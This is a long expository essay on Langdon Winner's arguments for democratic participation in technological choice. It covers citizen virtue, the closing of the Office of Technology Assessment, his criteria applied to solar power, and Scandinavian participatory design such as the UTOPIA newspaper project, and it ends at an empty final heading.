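# Langdon Winner on Democratic Participation in Technological Choice and Citizen Virtue

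## Winner's argument that citizens lack a role in technological choice

Langdon Winner (born 1944) is an American political theorist who studies who gains and loses power when a society builds a highway, a reactor or a computer network, and who had a say beforehand. He grew up in San Luis Obispo, California, and earned his degrees in political science at Berkeley. Bennett (2021), in *Technopolitics in a Twilight Civilization*, traces much of his outlook to a teacher there, Sheldon Wolin, one of a group of theorists who read the classics of political thought with present-day problems in mind. Winner became a professor at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York, served as president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology, and also wrote rock criticism for *Rolling Stone*. His best-known books are *Autonomous Technology* (1977), on the idea that technology has escaped human control,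 and *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), which takes its title from the sight of a grey whale surfacing near the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Durbin (2006), in *In Search of Discourse Synthesis*, classes him as a radical but non-Marxist critic of technology.

Winner's argument about citizens rests on the premise that technical arrangements distribute power. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), he argues that the design or layout of a thing can settle a dispute in a community much as a law would. He was responding to the common advice that only the social or economic system around a technology matters, never the technology itself. He thought this advice was a useful cure for naive determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own inner logic and then molds society, but not the whole truth. His famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island. According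 to the account he relied on, their builder made them too low for buses in order to keep people without cars away from the beaches. Historians have since disputed that motive, but the premise doesn't depend on it, because unintended effects also count. Schraube (2021), in *Langdon Winner's Theory of Technological Politics*, even ranks unintended effects as more politically significant, since nobody had imagined them in advance.

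Winner later settled on the term "political artifacts", which *Political Artifacts in Scandinavia* (Winner, 1994) defines as useful and productive devices and systems whose features also express relations of power, authority, freedom or justice. If a design can regulate people as a law does, it would seem to need some of the same safeguards, such as open debate and people with standing to object. Winner complained in the early 1990s that technological design had almost none.

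### Why politics and technology stayed apart

Winner argues at length that citizens lack a role in technological choice in "Citizen Virtues in a Technological Order", a 1992 essay in the journal *Inquiry*. He asks how the citizens of a democracy can and should take part in decisions about technology, and he begins with history because he finds that Western moral and political philosophy has almost nothing to offer on the question. L. M. Sacasas, a writer on technology, quotes the historical argument in "Langdon Winner On the Separation of Technology and Politics", a post on his blog, The Frailest Thing.

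Greek and Roman philosophers kept technical work out of politics because they thought poorly of it. *Techne*, the Greek word for craft or practical skill, meant manual labor and the mechanical arts, which they ranked well below public life. That attitude lasted through the Middle Ages. Modern liberal thinkers replaced this pessimism with all-out enthusiasm but still kept technology separate from politics, which Winner found ironic. They saw technological change as "progress" that was unstoppable, good for everyone, and the work of private people pursuing private gain. On this view, the state should stay out of the way, and anyone who wants to interfere bears the burden of proof. Citizens may still improve the material world, but only as buyers, investors or inventors.

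Winner covers two thousand years in a few pages, so his account is bound to be coarse, and his other work complicates it. Durbin reports that in an essay reprinted in *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner found Americans who still wanted industry to fit republican principles as late as the 1830s. The liberal separation therefore looks more like a settlement that one country reached during the nineteenth century than a permanent feature of modern thought. This probably helps Winner, because if people once treated the question as political, they can do so again.

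Feenberg (1992) argues in *Subversive Rationalization*, a paper in the same double issue of *Inquiry*, that corporate and military leaders and the professional associations of groups such as physicians and engineers make these decisions instead of citizens. In his view, they have far more control than elected politicians over how cities grow, which innovations go ahead, and what people experience as employees and patients.

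### Ritual advice and endless argument

Winner thought the lack of a defined public with recognized channels for taking part had two visible results in policy debates: experts give advice to no effect, and moral disagreements never end.

Winner drew on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre to explain these disagreements. In *After Virtue* (1981), MacIntyre argued that modern moral debates remain unresolved because the two sides reason from traditions with no common standard. Each side can be logical without giving the other a reason it must accept. Winner illustrated the same problem in technology policy with two arguments about automation, which Sacasas gives in The Frailest Thing's *Technology, Moral Discourse, and Political Communities*. One side says that international competition forces firms to cut costs, that computerizing offices and factories is the best way to do it, and that the greatest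 good of the greatest number justifies the lost jobs. The other says that an economy is only as strong as its workers' skills, that these skills pass from one generation to the next through practice, and that automation that removes them harms both the workers and what they can contribute.

The two arguments are a less pure case than Winner wanted, because both contain claims that evidence could test. Studies could show whether a given kind of automation raises output as much as its promoters say, and whether firms that de-skill their workers suffer for it later. Good answers would narrow the disagreement quite a bit, but someone would still have to decide how much lost craft a given saving is worth and who should bear the loss, and Winner's point holds for those decisions.

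When a technology raises ethical questions, the usual response is to consult what Winner called the values expert, a philosopher whom planners bring in at a certain stage of a project to solve the problems that happen to be ethical rather than technical. He imagined the planners reporting that everything else looked good and asking what had come back from "the ethics lab". In The Frailest Thing's *Token Ethicists and Non-existent Moral Communities*, Sacasas quotes Winner's admission that philosophers find the invitation flattering, since it is nice to think that someone cares. Winner acknowledged that he, like other writers on the ethics of technology, constantly said that "we" must decide this or ought to forbid that. The pronoun suggests a moral community ready to hear the advice and act on it, but such a community may not exist in any organized form. Winner therefore thought the first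 task was to ask who would make the judgments. He considered this a question for political philosophy, one that an ethics of individual conduct cannot answer alone.

The essay's central claim is that modern politics fails to provide "appropriate roles and institutions" in which people could legitimately try to define the common good in technology policy, even though good arguments and theories are available. A role here means a recognized place in the decision. Jurors have one in a trial, and the Scandinavian UTOPIA project gave one to newspaper workers in the design of their own computer system.

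Winner's claim that citizens lack a role in technological choice is too strong if read literally. American regulators were already taking public comment on proposed rules in 1992, and Congress had the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a small agency that studied and reported on new technologies. Winner did hedge by writing that there are "often" no persons or organizations with clear authority. His claim is better read as being about who could speak and when. The OTA wrote for legislators, and a public comment period opens after an agency has drafted a rule, when the technology usually already exists.

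Winner's argument is also in some tension with MacIntyre's. If people lack the shared practices that would let them agree, a new institution won't by itself produce agreement. It can produce a decision that the losers accept as fairly made, as courts and elections do among people who disagree about nearly everything, but Winner also hoped that taking part would change the participants.

### Citizen virtue

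The word "virtues" in his title refers to that hope. Citizen virtue means the judgment, knowledge and habits that people need to decide common affairs, and that they may acquire by deciding them. The idea is close to that of MacIntyre, who held that people learn virtues by taking part in shared practices, not from lectures.

Winner's most concrete account of the habits is in a later essay on the internet, *Technological Euphoria and Contemporary Citizenship* (Winner, 2005), which describes people who say what they think, listen to those who differ, and then look for common ground. He thought these habits depended largely on the setting. At a town meeting, people with different commitments have to reach a decision and face their neighbors the next day, while on an online forum a person can make a few hostile remarks and leave. People online also pick sources that suit them, whereas an old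 newspaper put a range of stories in front of everyone because its editors had to please a broad readership. If habits depend on settings, then citizens shut out of technological decisions have nowhere to learn how to make them, and opening those decisions would train the people who take part. Winner ends the essay with the promise of better technologies and, in the process, better citizens.

The mechanism is attractive, but Winner supports it more with contrast and recollection than with measurement. In the 2005 essay, he doesn't follow a group of people through a decision and check what they learned. Alfred Nordmann (2021), in *Epistemological Luddism*, a sympathetic reading of Winner, is less optimistic. He argues that participation is not an end in itself and doesn't guarantee that anyone learns anything. Nordmann emphasizes an exercise that Winner has long set his students, in which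 they pick a technology they depend on, disconnect from it for a week, and write down what happens. The exercise is meant to help them notice what people usually take for granted, since it is hard to judge a new system while taking all the existing ones as given. If Nordmann is right, a citizens' meeting without some such preparation could easily approve whatever the experts had proposed.

Competence is a further worry. Durbin mentions that the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, a fairly mild critic, thinks Winner should learn more technical detail about the issues he writes about. If a professor who has spent a career on the subject can be criticized for this, ordinary citizens have a lot to learn.

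### Rival remedies

Winner's fellow philosophers did not agree on which institutions to build. He edited a collection on the subject, *Democracy in a Technological Society* (1992), which came out the same year as the essay and is the ninth volume in the Philosophy and Technology series. The first part describes the problem, the second proposes solutions, and the third covers history and culture, with chapters on Russian engineers and on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger.

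The chapters in the middle part take widely different approaches. One is "Marxism and the Democratic Control of Technology", and a Marxist remedy normally seeks to change control of machines by changing who owns them. "Technology, Bayesian Policymaking, and Democratic Process" takes its name from a method of revising probabilities as evidence comes in, so its remedy concerns how decision-makers reason. "The Nuts and Bolts of Democracy" applies democratic theory to technological design. The first two remedies would not by themselves give citizens a say, since a state could own every factory and still run them from the top down, as the Soviet Union did, and a ministry could weigh its evidence flawlessly without consulting anyone.

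Winner's sympathies lay nearest to the third approach, and he had criteria for judging a design. But a writer at The New Atlantis, discussing the essay "Techne and Politeia", complained that Winner tries so hard to avoid simplistic answers that he ends up with no clear ones. The complaint has some force against "Citizen Virtues" too. Winner says there that roles and institutions are missing, but he leaves open who would fill them, what powers those people would have, and what would happen when they said no.

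### Don't markets already let people choose?

Someone who trusts markets can reply that citizens already have a role. People choose technologies every day by buying them, without having to attend meetings, and firms that misjudge them go under. A minority with unusual tastes can often buy what it wants even when it would lose a majority vote. Owners also have rights over what they design and sell. *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*, an essay directed at Feenberg, makes the related point that showing how experts' values and interests shape a technology does not by itself show that the public should control all technical design. Similarly, Winner's premise that designs distribute power establishes a right to participate only if people subject to power should have a say in it. Most democrats accept that principle for governments, but the main dispute is whether it also applies to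 design decisions in private firms.

During the 1980s and 1990s, Winner urged a wide public debate about networked computing while it was still taking shape. By Winner's account, Silicon Valley enthusiasts replied that the internet was democratic by nature and needed no steering, so government should let the market work. He called this philosophy cyber-libertarianism and named Esther Dyson, George Gilder and Alvin Toffler among its proponents.

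Winner conceded that markets have to respond to popular tastes, and that consumer goods, films and the internet had arguably played a democratizing role in culture. But he thought none of this had spread influence over decisions about power and policy. His main example was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which loosened American rules on who could own and control electronic communications. The cyber-libertarians praised it as a way to get cheap broadband. Winner acknowledged that many households now "have broadband", but he said that after the act, ownership of newspapers, radio and television quickly became concentrated in a few companies, and most people heard a narrower range of views.

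The example supports Winner's argument more than he spells out. The market resulted from an act of Congress, so there was a political choice about technology, and the industry took part in it while the general public was mostly absent. The example doesn't show that a public debate would have produced a better law.

A second example from the same essay is stronger against the market objection, though Winner used it to make a different point, about the decline of voting. Political parties had begun to draw district boundaries with computer models that predict voting preferences down to particular street intersections. He put the number of competitive seats in the House of Representatives at fewer than 40 out of 435. The parties acquired the software, and it affected everyone who lived in the districts, though voters were never its customers. Automation similarly affects workers who have no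 part in buying the machines. The market objection therefore keeps most of its force for a phone or a bicycle, which mostly affects the person who buys it, but weakens as more of a technology's effects fall on other people.

Winner also argued, on more practical grounds, that taxpayers are entitled to help shape new technologies because they fund much of the research behind them. Promoters in the private sector have an obvious conflict of interest, and elected officials are too often beholden to private interests.

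### Communities that technology has worn away

Even if the market objection fails, there may be nobody left to take up a role in technological choice. Sacasas, an admirer of Winner, raises this worry in The Frailest Thing. He argues that governance has to match the scale of the technology, so individual choices can't govern a system that operates across a whole society. That requires public consensus, and the larger the scale, the less likely it is that any moral community has the coherence or the authority to act. Such communities are scarce partly because existing technologies have already weakened them, and without them technology goes ungoverned and weakens them further. Sacasas calls this a vicious cycle and says he has no solution.

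In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner imagined a perverse spirit who wanted to make people feel powerless and turn politics into a remote spectacle. He wrote that the spirit's best plan would be to keep the systems people already have. In 2005 he cited the political scientist Robert Putnam, who had found that Americans had been steadily withdrawing from civic life since the Second World War and blamed much of this on television.

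Sacasas's modest suggestion is to start with whatever communities remain between the individual and the state, and let them apply their existing habits of deliberation to the technologies their members adopt. He points to the Amish, whose shared moral tradition sets limits on the technology they use, but grants that modern society is hardly comparable in scale or complexity. The difference in scale matters because an Amish district can decide about telephones for its own members but not how the national telephone network will work.

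Winner's hope about citizen virtue faces a circular problem. If people become capable citizens by taking part, and can take part only once they are capable, they can never begin. But they can start small, and the first citizens' meeting doesn't have to be a good one. Winner claimed no more than this in 2005, when he wrote that public involvement in emerging technologies was probably not the most important remedy for American politics but would be a start.

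### The office that Congress closed

Winner's account of what became of one possible start, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), also bears on the objection. In 2020 the Society for Social Studies of Science awarded him its Bernal Prize, jointly with the anthropologist Sharon Traweek, and he spent most of his acceptance lecture on the agency's history. *The Democratic Shaping of Technology* (Winner, 2021) traces the OTA from its founding in 1972, through hundreds of reports, to 1995, when the new Republican majority under Newt Gingrich cut off its funds.

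Winner was never an uncritical admirer of technology assessment. Bennett notes that in 1972 Winner published an attack on the movement as unequipped for the deepest questions. In the lecture he concedes that the agency was never especially consequential. He and other friendly outsiders kept proposing that it admit ordinary citizens, but they made little headway. He recalls that at its meetings in Washington, scholars talked around an inner rectangle of tables while observers, many from business firms, sat in an outer one. The observers accepted assessment as long as Congress didn't interfere with profitable plans. There was no place, he recalls, for people outside government and the professions.

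The history suggests that Sacasas's circle, in which technology dissolves the communities that could govern it, is at most part of the explanation. Several European countries kept similar offices after the American one closed, and Winner says that some have flourished. Those countries have television, highways and computers too, so if the circle were the whole explanation, their offices should also have struggled. Winner hypothesizes that social democracies leave more room for this kind of civic engagement, while American liberalism was too weak to protect it against the belief in free markets that spread from the late 1970s. He doesn't test this hypothesis. If he is right, the obstacle lies in party politics and political economy, which can change within a few elections.

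Winner closed the lecture by proposing that the Democratic Party revive the OTA and attach to it a citizens' council in each of the 435 congressional districts. The councils, with members perhaps selected at random, would do research and organize public debates on technological change. He had made a similar proposal to Congress in 2003, in testimony on nanotechnology. Bennett reads the plan as a reply to Wolin, who thought that real self-government arises in moments of revolt and fades once institutions and their experts take over. The councils would try to sustain it permanently within an agency.

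The Democrats won the presidency that November, with slim margins in Congress. In a postscript dated July 2021, Winner called the new administration's proposals on energy and climate sensible. He also wrote that his hopes for bringing democratic deliberation into the shaping of technology seemed "more remote than ever". He blamed an opposition party that had abandoned ordinary negotiation, and social media that fed conspiracy theories and hostility to science.

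## Solar electricity and Winner's criteria for a democratic technology

The last chapter of Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) offers three rules that citizens with a role in technological choice could use to tell a good design from a bad one. Technologies should have a scale and structure that are "immediately intelligible to nonexperts". They should have "a high degree of flexibility and mutability", so that they don't fix the pattern of people's lives for good. And people should rank technologies that foster more dependency as inferior. Winner's reason is that people who rely for their existence on systems they neither understand nor control aren't free to change them. He also demanded that planning, construction and control be open, as far as possible, to everyone who will live with the results.

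Winner proposed these ideas with considerable doubt. He introduced them as things he "could" suggest and admitted that they had "overtones of utopianism and unreality". Existing technologies were already in place, and nobody had a body of knowledge that showed how to build differently. When he imagined readers calling his ideas impractical, he answered that this was the point. People had stopped thinking consciously about the technical side of life, so any attempt to start again would look absurd at first. That may be so, but it doesn't help a town council decide on a proposal. He came closer to offering such help in "Techne and Politeia", a 1983 essay that he reprinted in 1986.

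### A constitution that nobody drafted

*Politeia* is the Greek word for the constitution of a city-state. Plato thought that making one was a craft, and he compared himself to a shipwright laying down a keel. In an essay in *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (1986) reversed the comparison and argued that technical systems now serve partly as a constitution. They determine what size organizations should be, who may give orders and where power should lie. He called the result a sociotechnical constitution and thought the modern one had five main features.

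- Modern transport and communication let a few centers control events over a wide area.
- Organizations grow to a size that earlier generations would have called gigantic.
- People inside them give and take orders along a long chain of command, so workplaces are mostly authoritarian even in democracies.
- Large systems crowd out other ways of doing things, as agribusiness did to small farms.
- Large organizations gain power over the forces that supposedly restrain them. Advertisers, for instance, adjust what people want to what firms already make.

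The delegates who wrote the American Constitution in 1787 studied and debated each feature they put into it. Winner contrasts them with builders of technical systems such as Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and the electricity magnate Samuel Insull, who thought about profit, control and the pleasure of inventing, and seldom about the justice of the society they were helping to shape. He grants that causes other than technology also produced the five features. This concession is larger than he suggests, because a firm's steep hierarchy may be due to its shareholders, and new machines wouldn't change that.

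Winner calls each area of the sociotechnical constitution, such as electricity supply or broadcast television, a regime of instrumentality, a set of rules that people live under much as they live under a government. When someone proposes a new system, he argues, citizens or their representatives should ask how well it fits their best sense of who they are and what they want their society to be. They should also ask who gains and who loses power, and whether the resulting conditions are compatible with equality, social justice and the common good. Winner wanted institutions where experts and citizens would regularly debate these questions face to face, and he later complained that such institutions were missing.

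Winner also held that people should exclude a technology altogether if it is incompatible with the kind of society they deliberately choose and redesign can't fix that. He distinguished flexible technologies, whose political effects depend on how people build them, from inherently political ones, which bring a particular pattern of authority with them however they are designed. His example of an inherently political technology was a nuclear industry that recycles plutonium as fuel. Thieves could make a weapon from stolen plutonium, so the state would have strong reasons to vet workers, tap telephones and watch ordinary citizens. He cited a legal study by Russell Ayres, who expected that after a theft the case for "literally turning the country upside down" would be overwhelming.

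Solar power is one of the flexible technologies. Winner argued that its social effects would depend on both the hardware and the institutions around it, whereas some of its supporters believed it was intrinsically democratic.

### Three ways to build it

Winner chose photovoltaic cells, which turn sunlight directly into electricity, as his worked example because nobody had yet settled the form of the industry. Engineers could build large solar farms that feed the existing grid, separate systems on the roofs of homes, schools and factories, or medium-sized systems for whole neighborhoods. He listed questions still to be answered, including who should own the systems and how large they should be, but he didn't go through the three designs one by one.

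If a town chooses a solar farm, very little changes for a household except the source of its electricity. It pays the same kind of bill to the same kind of company, and depends on that company as much as it did when the electricity came from coal. The company and its investors keep the power they had. The farm does reasonably well on Winner's criterion of flexibility, since solar panels are far easier to remove than a nuclear reactor.

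Rooftop solar panels give their owner a small power plant that she can inspect, enlarge or switch off. Her dependency falls less than one might expect, because most rooftop systems today are connected to the grid, unlike the "stand-alone systems" Winner wrote of. Owners draw on the grid at night, and their panels shut down in a blackout unless they have a battery and the right equipment. Equality is a bigger problem, because a household needs a suitable roof and some money or credit, which leaves out many tenants. When owners buy less electricity from the grid, other customers may also pay more of the cost of the wires.

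A neighborhood system with a few hundred members, such as an array behind a school, could include tenants. Members would also have to make decisions together, such as what to charge and whether to expand. If people acquire citizen virtue by practice, this design gives them the most practice. It also requires the most evening meetings, and a few energetic members could easily end up running everything.

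No single design does best on all of Winner's tests. Rooftop systems do best on dependency but badly on equality, while the neighborhood system does best on participation. Winner said only that a "more flexible, more democratic principle" might be desirable, and that it could spread responsibility to more people and bring some diversity into the sociotechnical constitution. A mixture of all three designs would probably serve diversity best.

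### What people built

Winner didn't expect any of this to happen. He predicted that solar electricity would be as physically and institutionally centralized as most modern technologies. Government-funded researchers were looking for the most efficient product to sell through the private sector, and multinational oil companies had bought up the smaller firms in the field.

He was mostly right about physical centralization in the United States. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal agency for energy statistics, classes a plant as utility-scale if it has at least one megawatt of capacity. Such plants generated 296,000 gigawatt-hours of solar electricity in 2025, 34% more than in 2024 (EIA, 2026). Smaller systems have grown too, as EIA's *U.S. small-scale solar generation has quadrupled in the last decade* (2026) shows, but the large plants are growing faster. Citing EIA data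 for January to May 2026, North American Clean Energy's *During the past year renewables battery storage added 61.3 GW* (2026) gives 135,813 gigawatt-hours for utility-scale solar and 41,973 for small-scale, so the small systems produced 23.6% of the total. Electrek (2026) reports that utility-scale output was 21.6% higher than in the same months of 2025 and small-scale output 12.8% higher. Those rates imply that the small systems' share was 25.0% a year earlier.

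These figures measure the size of plants, which is only half of the prediction. A homeowner may lease her panels from a large company that controls them remotely, and a rural cooperative may own a solar farm. A neighborhood system could be above or below the one-megawatt line. Testing Winner's claim about institutional centralization requires figures on ownership and control.

In Australia, by contrast, rooftops generate more electricity than solar farms do. Much the same panels are on sale in both countries, so the technology didn't force the American result, and Winner was right that there was a choice to make. But Australians didn't first hold the kind of public deliberation about the shape of the electricity system that he wanted. They got their rooftop systems mainly because millions of households bought panels with government subsidies, so a country can apparently get much of the decentralized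 hardware without that deliberation.

### Letting efficiency decide

Winner objected to letting cost settle the question, as the usual defense of the solar farm does when it cites a cheaper kilowatt-hour, though he didn't deny that cost matters. He thought Americans had come to treat efficiency as a way to reach the goals of democracy without practicing it. In the energy debates of the 1970s, advocates of every system had to argue that theirs was the efficient one, whatever its effect on the distribution of wealth and power.

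Winner's main example was an ally, Amory Lovins, the leading advocate of "soft energy paths". Lovins believed that the social consequences of energy choices mattered most, and he blamed conventional energy for centralization, vulnerability and repression. Yet he based his argument on economics and engineering. He assured readers that they didn't need to make a "heroic decision" to pay more for social reasons, because the more attractive system was also cheaper. Winner asked what Lovins would have done if the analysis had shown that it was more expensive. Winner thought that people who hide their real aims behind an argument about efficiency may win, but that they help make it unacceptable to state such aims openly.

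Solar power has since made that hypothetical question real. Installing thousands of identical panels in a field usually costs less per panel than installing them house by house. Anyone who supported solar only because it was cheap now has a reason to prefer solar farms.

Lovins's strategy still had some merit. People who disagree about the good society can often agree that lower energy bills are better. Poor households also spend a larger share of their income on energy, so cost is partly a question of justice, and a public debate about justice would have to include it.

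Winner complained that other considerations never get into the debate. Some of his colleagues were studying electronic funds transfer, then a new way to move money between banks. They concluded that it could shift power from small banks to large ones and endanger privacy, and asked him how to present these dangers to policy makers. Winner ironically advised them to show that heavy exposure to it causes cancer in laboratory animals. His point was that policy makers would listen to warnings about health, scarce resources, pollution, endangered species or extreme social stress, but not about a change in who held power.

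The global financial crisis bears on Winner's banking example. Lippard, in *Winner's techne and politeia, 22 years later*, notes that the crisis exposed the danger of banks that are "too big to fail". It prompted a Senate bill that would have let regulators force institutions with more than $50 billion in assets into liquidation. Legislators could evidently treat concentrated power as a reason to act, but it took a catastrophe to persuade them, roughly as Winner's joke implied.

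Winner said he wouldn't ask anyone to make "exorbitant economic sacrifices", but he named no sum. The cost of putting other considerations first can be illustrated with a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year, which is close to the American average. This example assumes that rooftop solar costs ten cents more per kilowatt-hour than electricity from a solar farm. North American Clean Energy's *In 2025 YTD renewables provided 26% of U.S. electricity* (2025) puts solar at 9% of American electricity, so about 900 of the household's kilowatt-hours would be solar. Getting all of them from roofs instead of solar farms would cost an extra $90 a year. If solar supplied half of the household's electricity, the extra cost would be $500 a year.

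Few people would call $90 exorbitant, but $500 is a serious sum for a poor family. The sacrifice therefore grows as solar power spreads, unless the cost gap shrinks. Both sums would be lower if the calculation included any savings on long-distance power lines.

### Do the criteria decide anything?

Alan Jacobs, the New Atlantis writer who found no clear answers in "Techne and Politeia", allowed that the fault might be his as a reader. The solar case suggests that he was partly right. Winner's questions bring out facts that a price comparison omits, such as the position of tenants. But when a design reduces dependency for some people and leaves others worse off, Winner doesn't say in the essay whether the gain or the loss should count for more.

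The philosopher Joseph Pitt makes nearly the opposite complaint. Durbin reports Pitt's charge that Winner prejudges issues. Pitt wants philosophers to find out what they can know about a particular technology, and to learn from experience with it, before they criticize it. He attacked the passage about the whale and the reactor as an appeal to the emotions on behalf of an ideology. Davis Baird replied that Winner was trying to change the values people brought to decisions about nuclear power, which might lead to different decisions.

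Pitt's charge that Winner prejudged solar power is only partly fair. Winner warned enthusiasts against assuming that renewable energy would be democratic. But he seemed to assume that smaller systems would be more democratic than large ones, and he didn't consider who would be unable to own a small one. Pitt's advice also has a difficulty, because people gain experience with a power system only after they have built it. Winner thought many of the crucial choices had to come at "the genesis of each new technology", when there is little experience to learn from.

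More technical knowledge would have helped him at that stage, as Kristin Shrader-Frechette urged. Batteries, control equipment and the rules for connecting to the grid determine whether panels make a household less dependent. A citizen who doesn't know this could apply Winner's rule conscientiously and get the wrong answer.

Durbin wants something more practical from philosophers. He follows the American pragmatist John Dewey, who he believes would tell theorists to be less abstract and work on concrete reforms, and he thinks Winner was moving in that direction. His evidence includes a lecture in which Winner proposed turning the site of the Diablo Canyon reactor into a public park, though Durbin accepts that this was partly a joke. The questions about solar power are better evidence, because a state utility commission could put them to the next company that applies to build a plant.

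### When citizens choose the solar farm

Suppose the town studies all three designs, hears from experts and tenants, and votes for the farm because it is cheaper. The people affected have taken part, as Winner's rule on procedure requires, but they have chosen the design that does worst on dependency. His criteria therefore give grounds for calling the vote a democratic success and also for saying that the town picked the less democratic technology.

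Gerald Doppelt raised a parallel problem for Andrew Feenberg in *What Sort of Ethics Does Technology Require?*. Feenberg treated it as a gain for democracy when ordinary users win influence over a technology. Doppelt replied that this depends on what they use the influence for, since a group of workers might win safer or more pleasant machines and other people might lose their jobs as a result. He contrasted two of Feenberg's cases. French users of the Minitel network turned an information service into a way to send messages, while disabled Americans won ramps on streets and public buildings. The users had influence in both cases, but Doppelt thought only the ramps clearly made society more democratic, because they let disabled people exercise the same rights as everyone else. The ramps would have done so even if somebody else had campaigned for them.

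Doppelt also argued that designers in private firms draw their authority from the owners' property rights as well as from expertise. Solar power is an odd case because property rights support both sides. A farmer can appeal to them when she leases a field to a solar company, and so can a homeowner who wants panels on her own roof.

Feenberg answered that people who protest about a particular good are often also claiming agency, the capacity to act for themselves in a society that experts increasingly run. On this view, taking part is itself a benefit, so a town that voted for the farm would gain something even if its electricity system stayed centralized. Winner's hopes for citizen virtue are similar, but they don't settle how much cheaper electricity would have to be before the town should give up running its own system.

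Winner doesn't discuss what would happen if citizens voted for the centralized design. He asks whether Americans still share any ends besides affluence and the avoidance of cancer, and concedes that they may not. He wants democratic debate to produce the standards for judging technology, and he presents his preference for decentralized solar power as a question to readers. This suggests that he would have argued against the centralized design but accepted the result of the vote.

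Winner's comparison with a constitution suggests a way to sort such cases, though he doesn't develop it. Constitutions leave most matters to ordinary votes and protect a few things from them, including the liberties people need to reconsider later. Under that scheme, the solar farm is an ordinary matter, because the town can add rooftop systems in ten years if it changes its mind. Voters would treat the rule on dependency as one argument to weigh. The exclusion rule would apply only to technologies that threaten the protected liberties, as Winner feared plutonium fuel would.

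Someone would still have to judge which technologies those are, and that judgment would rest on a prediction. France has recycled plutonium into reactor fuel under heavy guard for decades and has remained a democracy, though it hasn't had to deal with the large theft that Ayres had in mind.

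## A newspaper system designed with its workers

The town in the solar example votes on designs that engineers have already drawn up. Winner also wanted people to take part in the planning itself, which unions and computer scientists in Scandinavia had been trying since the 1970s. Their approach became known as participatory design, in which a system's future users share in the design work and the decisions. Its best-known project, UTOPIA, was started in the early 1980s to develop computer tools for newspapers with the people who would use them.

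### What Winner saw in Scandinavia

Winner had followed these projects in print and spent 1991–92 in Oslo. In "Political Artifacts in Scandinavia" (1994), he contrasts them with a case he had studied, the dockworkers of the American West Coast. Their left-wing union had a record of successful strikes. But when the shipping companies mechanized the docks, they always presented the new machines to the union as finished. The union could bargain only over pay, work rules and who would run the equipment, and it eventually accepted cash settlements that let members retire early. Some of the men Winner interviewed moved to a fishing community south of San Francisco, where larger trawlers full of electronics then made their small boats uncompetitive.

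The Scandinavian projects impressed Winner because they treated a say in design as "a basic right that derives from citizenship, not just property ownership". They also assumed that ordinary people already know much that is useful to designers and can learn more. He saw some promise that "something close to the public interest itself might emerge".

Winner didn't feel qualified to judge whether the projects had fulfilled this promise, but he had doubts. UTOPIA's screens looked to him a lot like those of the Macintosh and Windows, so he asked why anyone should bother with democratic design if commercial firms produced the same thing. He also worried that the changes were cosmetic. As a warning, he cited William Morris, who made a profound critique of industrialism and then produced lovely wallpaper with the same mechanized processes everyone else used.

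### From bargaining to design

The tradition began in Norway in 1970, when the Iron and Metal Workers' Union started its own research with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Ehn recounts in *Scandinavian Design* that the first plan, in which researchers would study computerized planning systems with the union's help, failed because the union people couldn't apply the findings at work. The project then reversed the roles, so that groups of workers at four workplaces chose the problems and the researchers helped them. The groups met at least twice a week for two or three hours, with homework in between. One outcome was a national agreement in 1975 that gave employees' representatives access to documentation about computer systems.

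A Swedish successor, DEMOS, worked with a locomotive repair shop in Örebro. The state railway was introducing a system that divided repairs into tiny steps, such as crawling into position and removing a cotter pin, and set a time for each. The union had representatives in management's project groups but little influence, so it formed its own 14-member investigation group. This group concluded that the system had to stop until the two sides reached an agreement. Management officially accepted this and set up two small planning groups. In practice the repair workers did the design, and a technical specialist made only minor adjustments. The workers proposed that everyone learn the whole repair job and that teams plan their own work.

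Sweden's Joint Regulation Act, in force from January 1977, helped by requiring employers to negotiate with the local union before making major changes and by giving unions a right to information. Prime Minister Olof Palme called it the greatest reform since universal suffrage. But if negotiations failed, the employer still decided, and many union members were disappointed.

Ehn and his colleagues concluded that unions could influence how an employer introduced a machine, but that the machines on the market left unions too little to bargain for. The next step was to design an alternative.

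### Cardboard printers and wooden mice

UTOPIA is a Scandinavian acronym for training, technology and products from a quality-of-work perspective. The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union started the project because computers threatened page make-up, the skilled job of arranging text and pictures on a newspaper page. According to the design historian Göransdotter (2024), the unions feared that employers wanted layout tools almost anyone could use, which would devalue the craft and lower its wages. The historian Lundin (2011) adds in *Designing Democracy* that the occupation had already nearly disappeared in the United States and Britain.

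About fifteen people took part. Five were union members, four in Stockholm and one in Aarhus, according to *Co-operative Design*, a retrospective by Bødker, Ehn and two other researchers from the project. The researchers came from the Swedish Center for Working Life, the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and Aarhus University. Most of the money came from the Center and the National Board for Technical Development. A wage tax on all employers financed the Center, so employers indirectly helped pay for research that openly took the workers' side.

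The researchers and graphic workers began by teaching each other what computers could do and how people make up a page. They visited workplaces, laboratories and vendors together. But the graphic workers couldn't do much with the diagrams of information flows that the researchers usually drew.

The project solved this problem with mock-ups, which it introduced in 1982. The group built a laser printer from cardboard, mice from wood and menus from paper, and used slide projectors to imitate a screen. Workers could then go through the motions of making up a page with equipment that didn't exist yet, and notice where it got in their way. A box of waxed cards let them try different ways of dividing the work.

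Stewart-Halevy, in *News from Nowhere*, sees a paradox in such props because designers invited people in to get rid of indirect representation, then filled the room with representations. Ehn's theory of mock-ups, which draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, offers an answer. Ehn argues that a model is useful in design because it reminds people of what they know how to do, including things they could never have put in a written specification, regardless of how accurately it pictures the future system.

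In 1983 the group also published requirements that unions could use in negotiations when an employer proposed new technology. It wrote requirements for TIPS, a text and image system that the state-owned publisher and computer supplier Liber was developing. The Social Democratic newspaper *Aftonbladet* in Stockholm ran a pilot installation of only the image-processing part in real production.

Sources agree that UTOPIA began its main work in 1981, after a research program in 1980, but they disagree about when it ended. Lundin gives 1986, Göransdotter says it ran actively until 1985, and Bødker and colleagues give both dates. Most likely the design work ended in 1985, the year of the final newsletter, and reporting continued into 1986. By then the project had produced 20 reports in Swedish or Danish. Bødker and colleagues say the 48-page newsletter went to the union's roughly 50,000 members,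 while Göransdotter puts the print run at 45,000.

### What came of it

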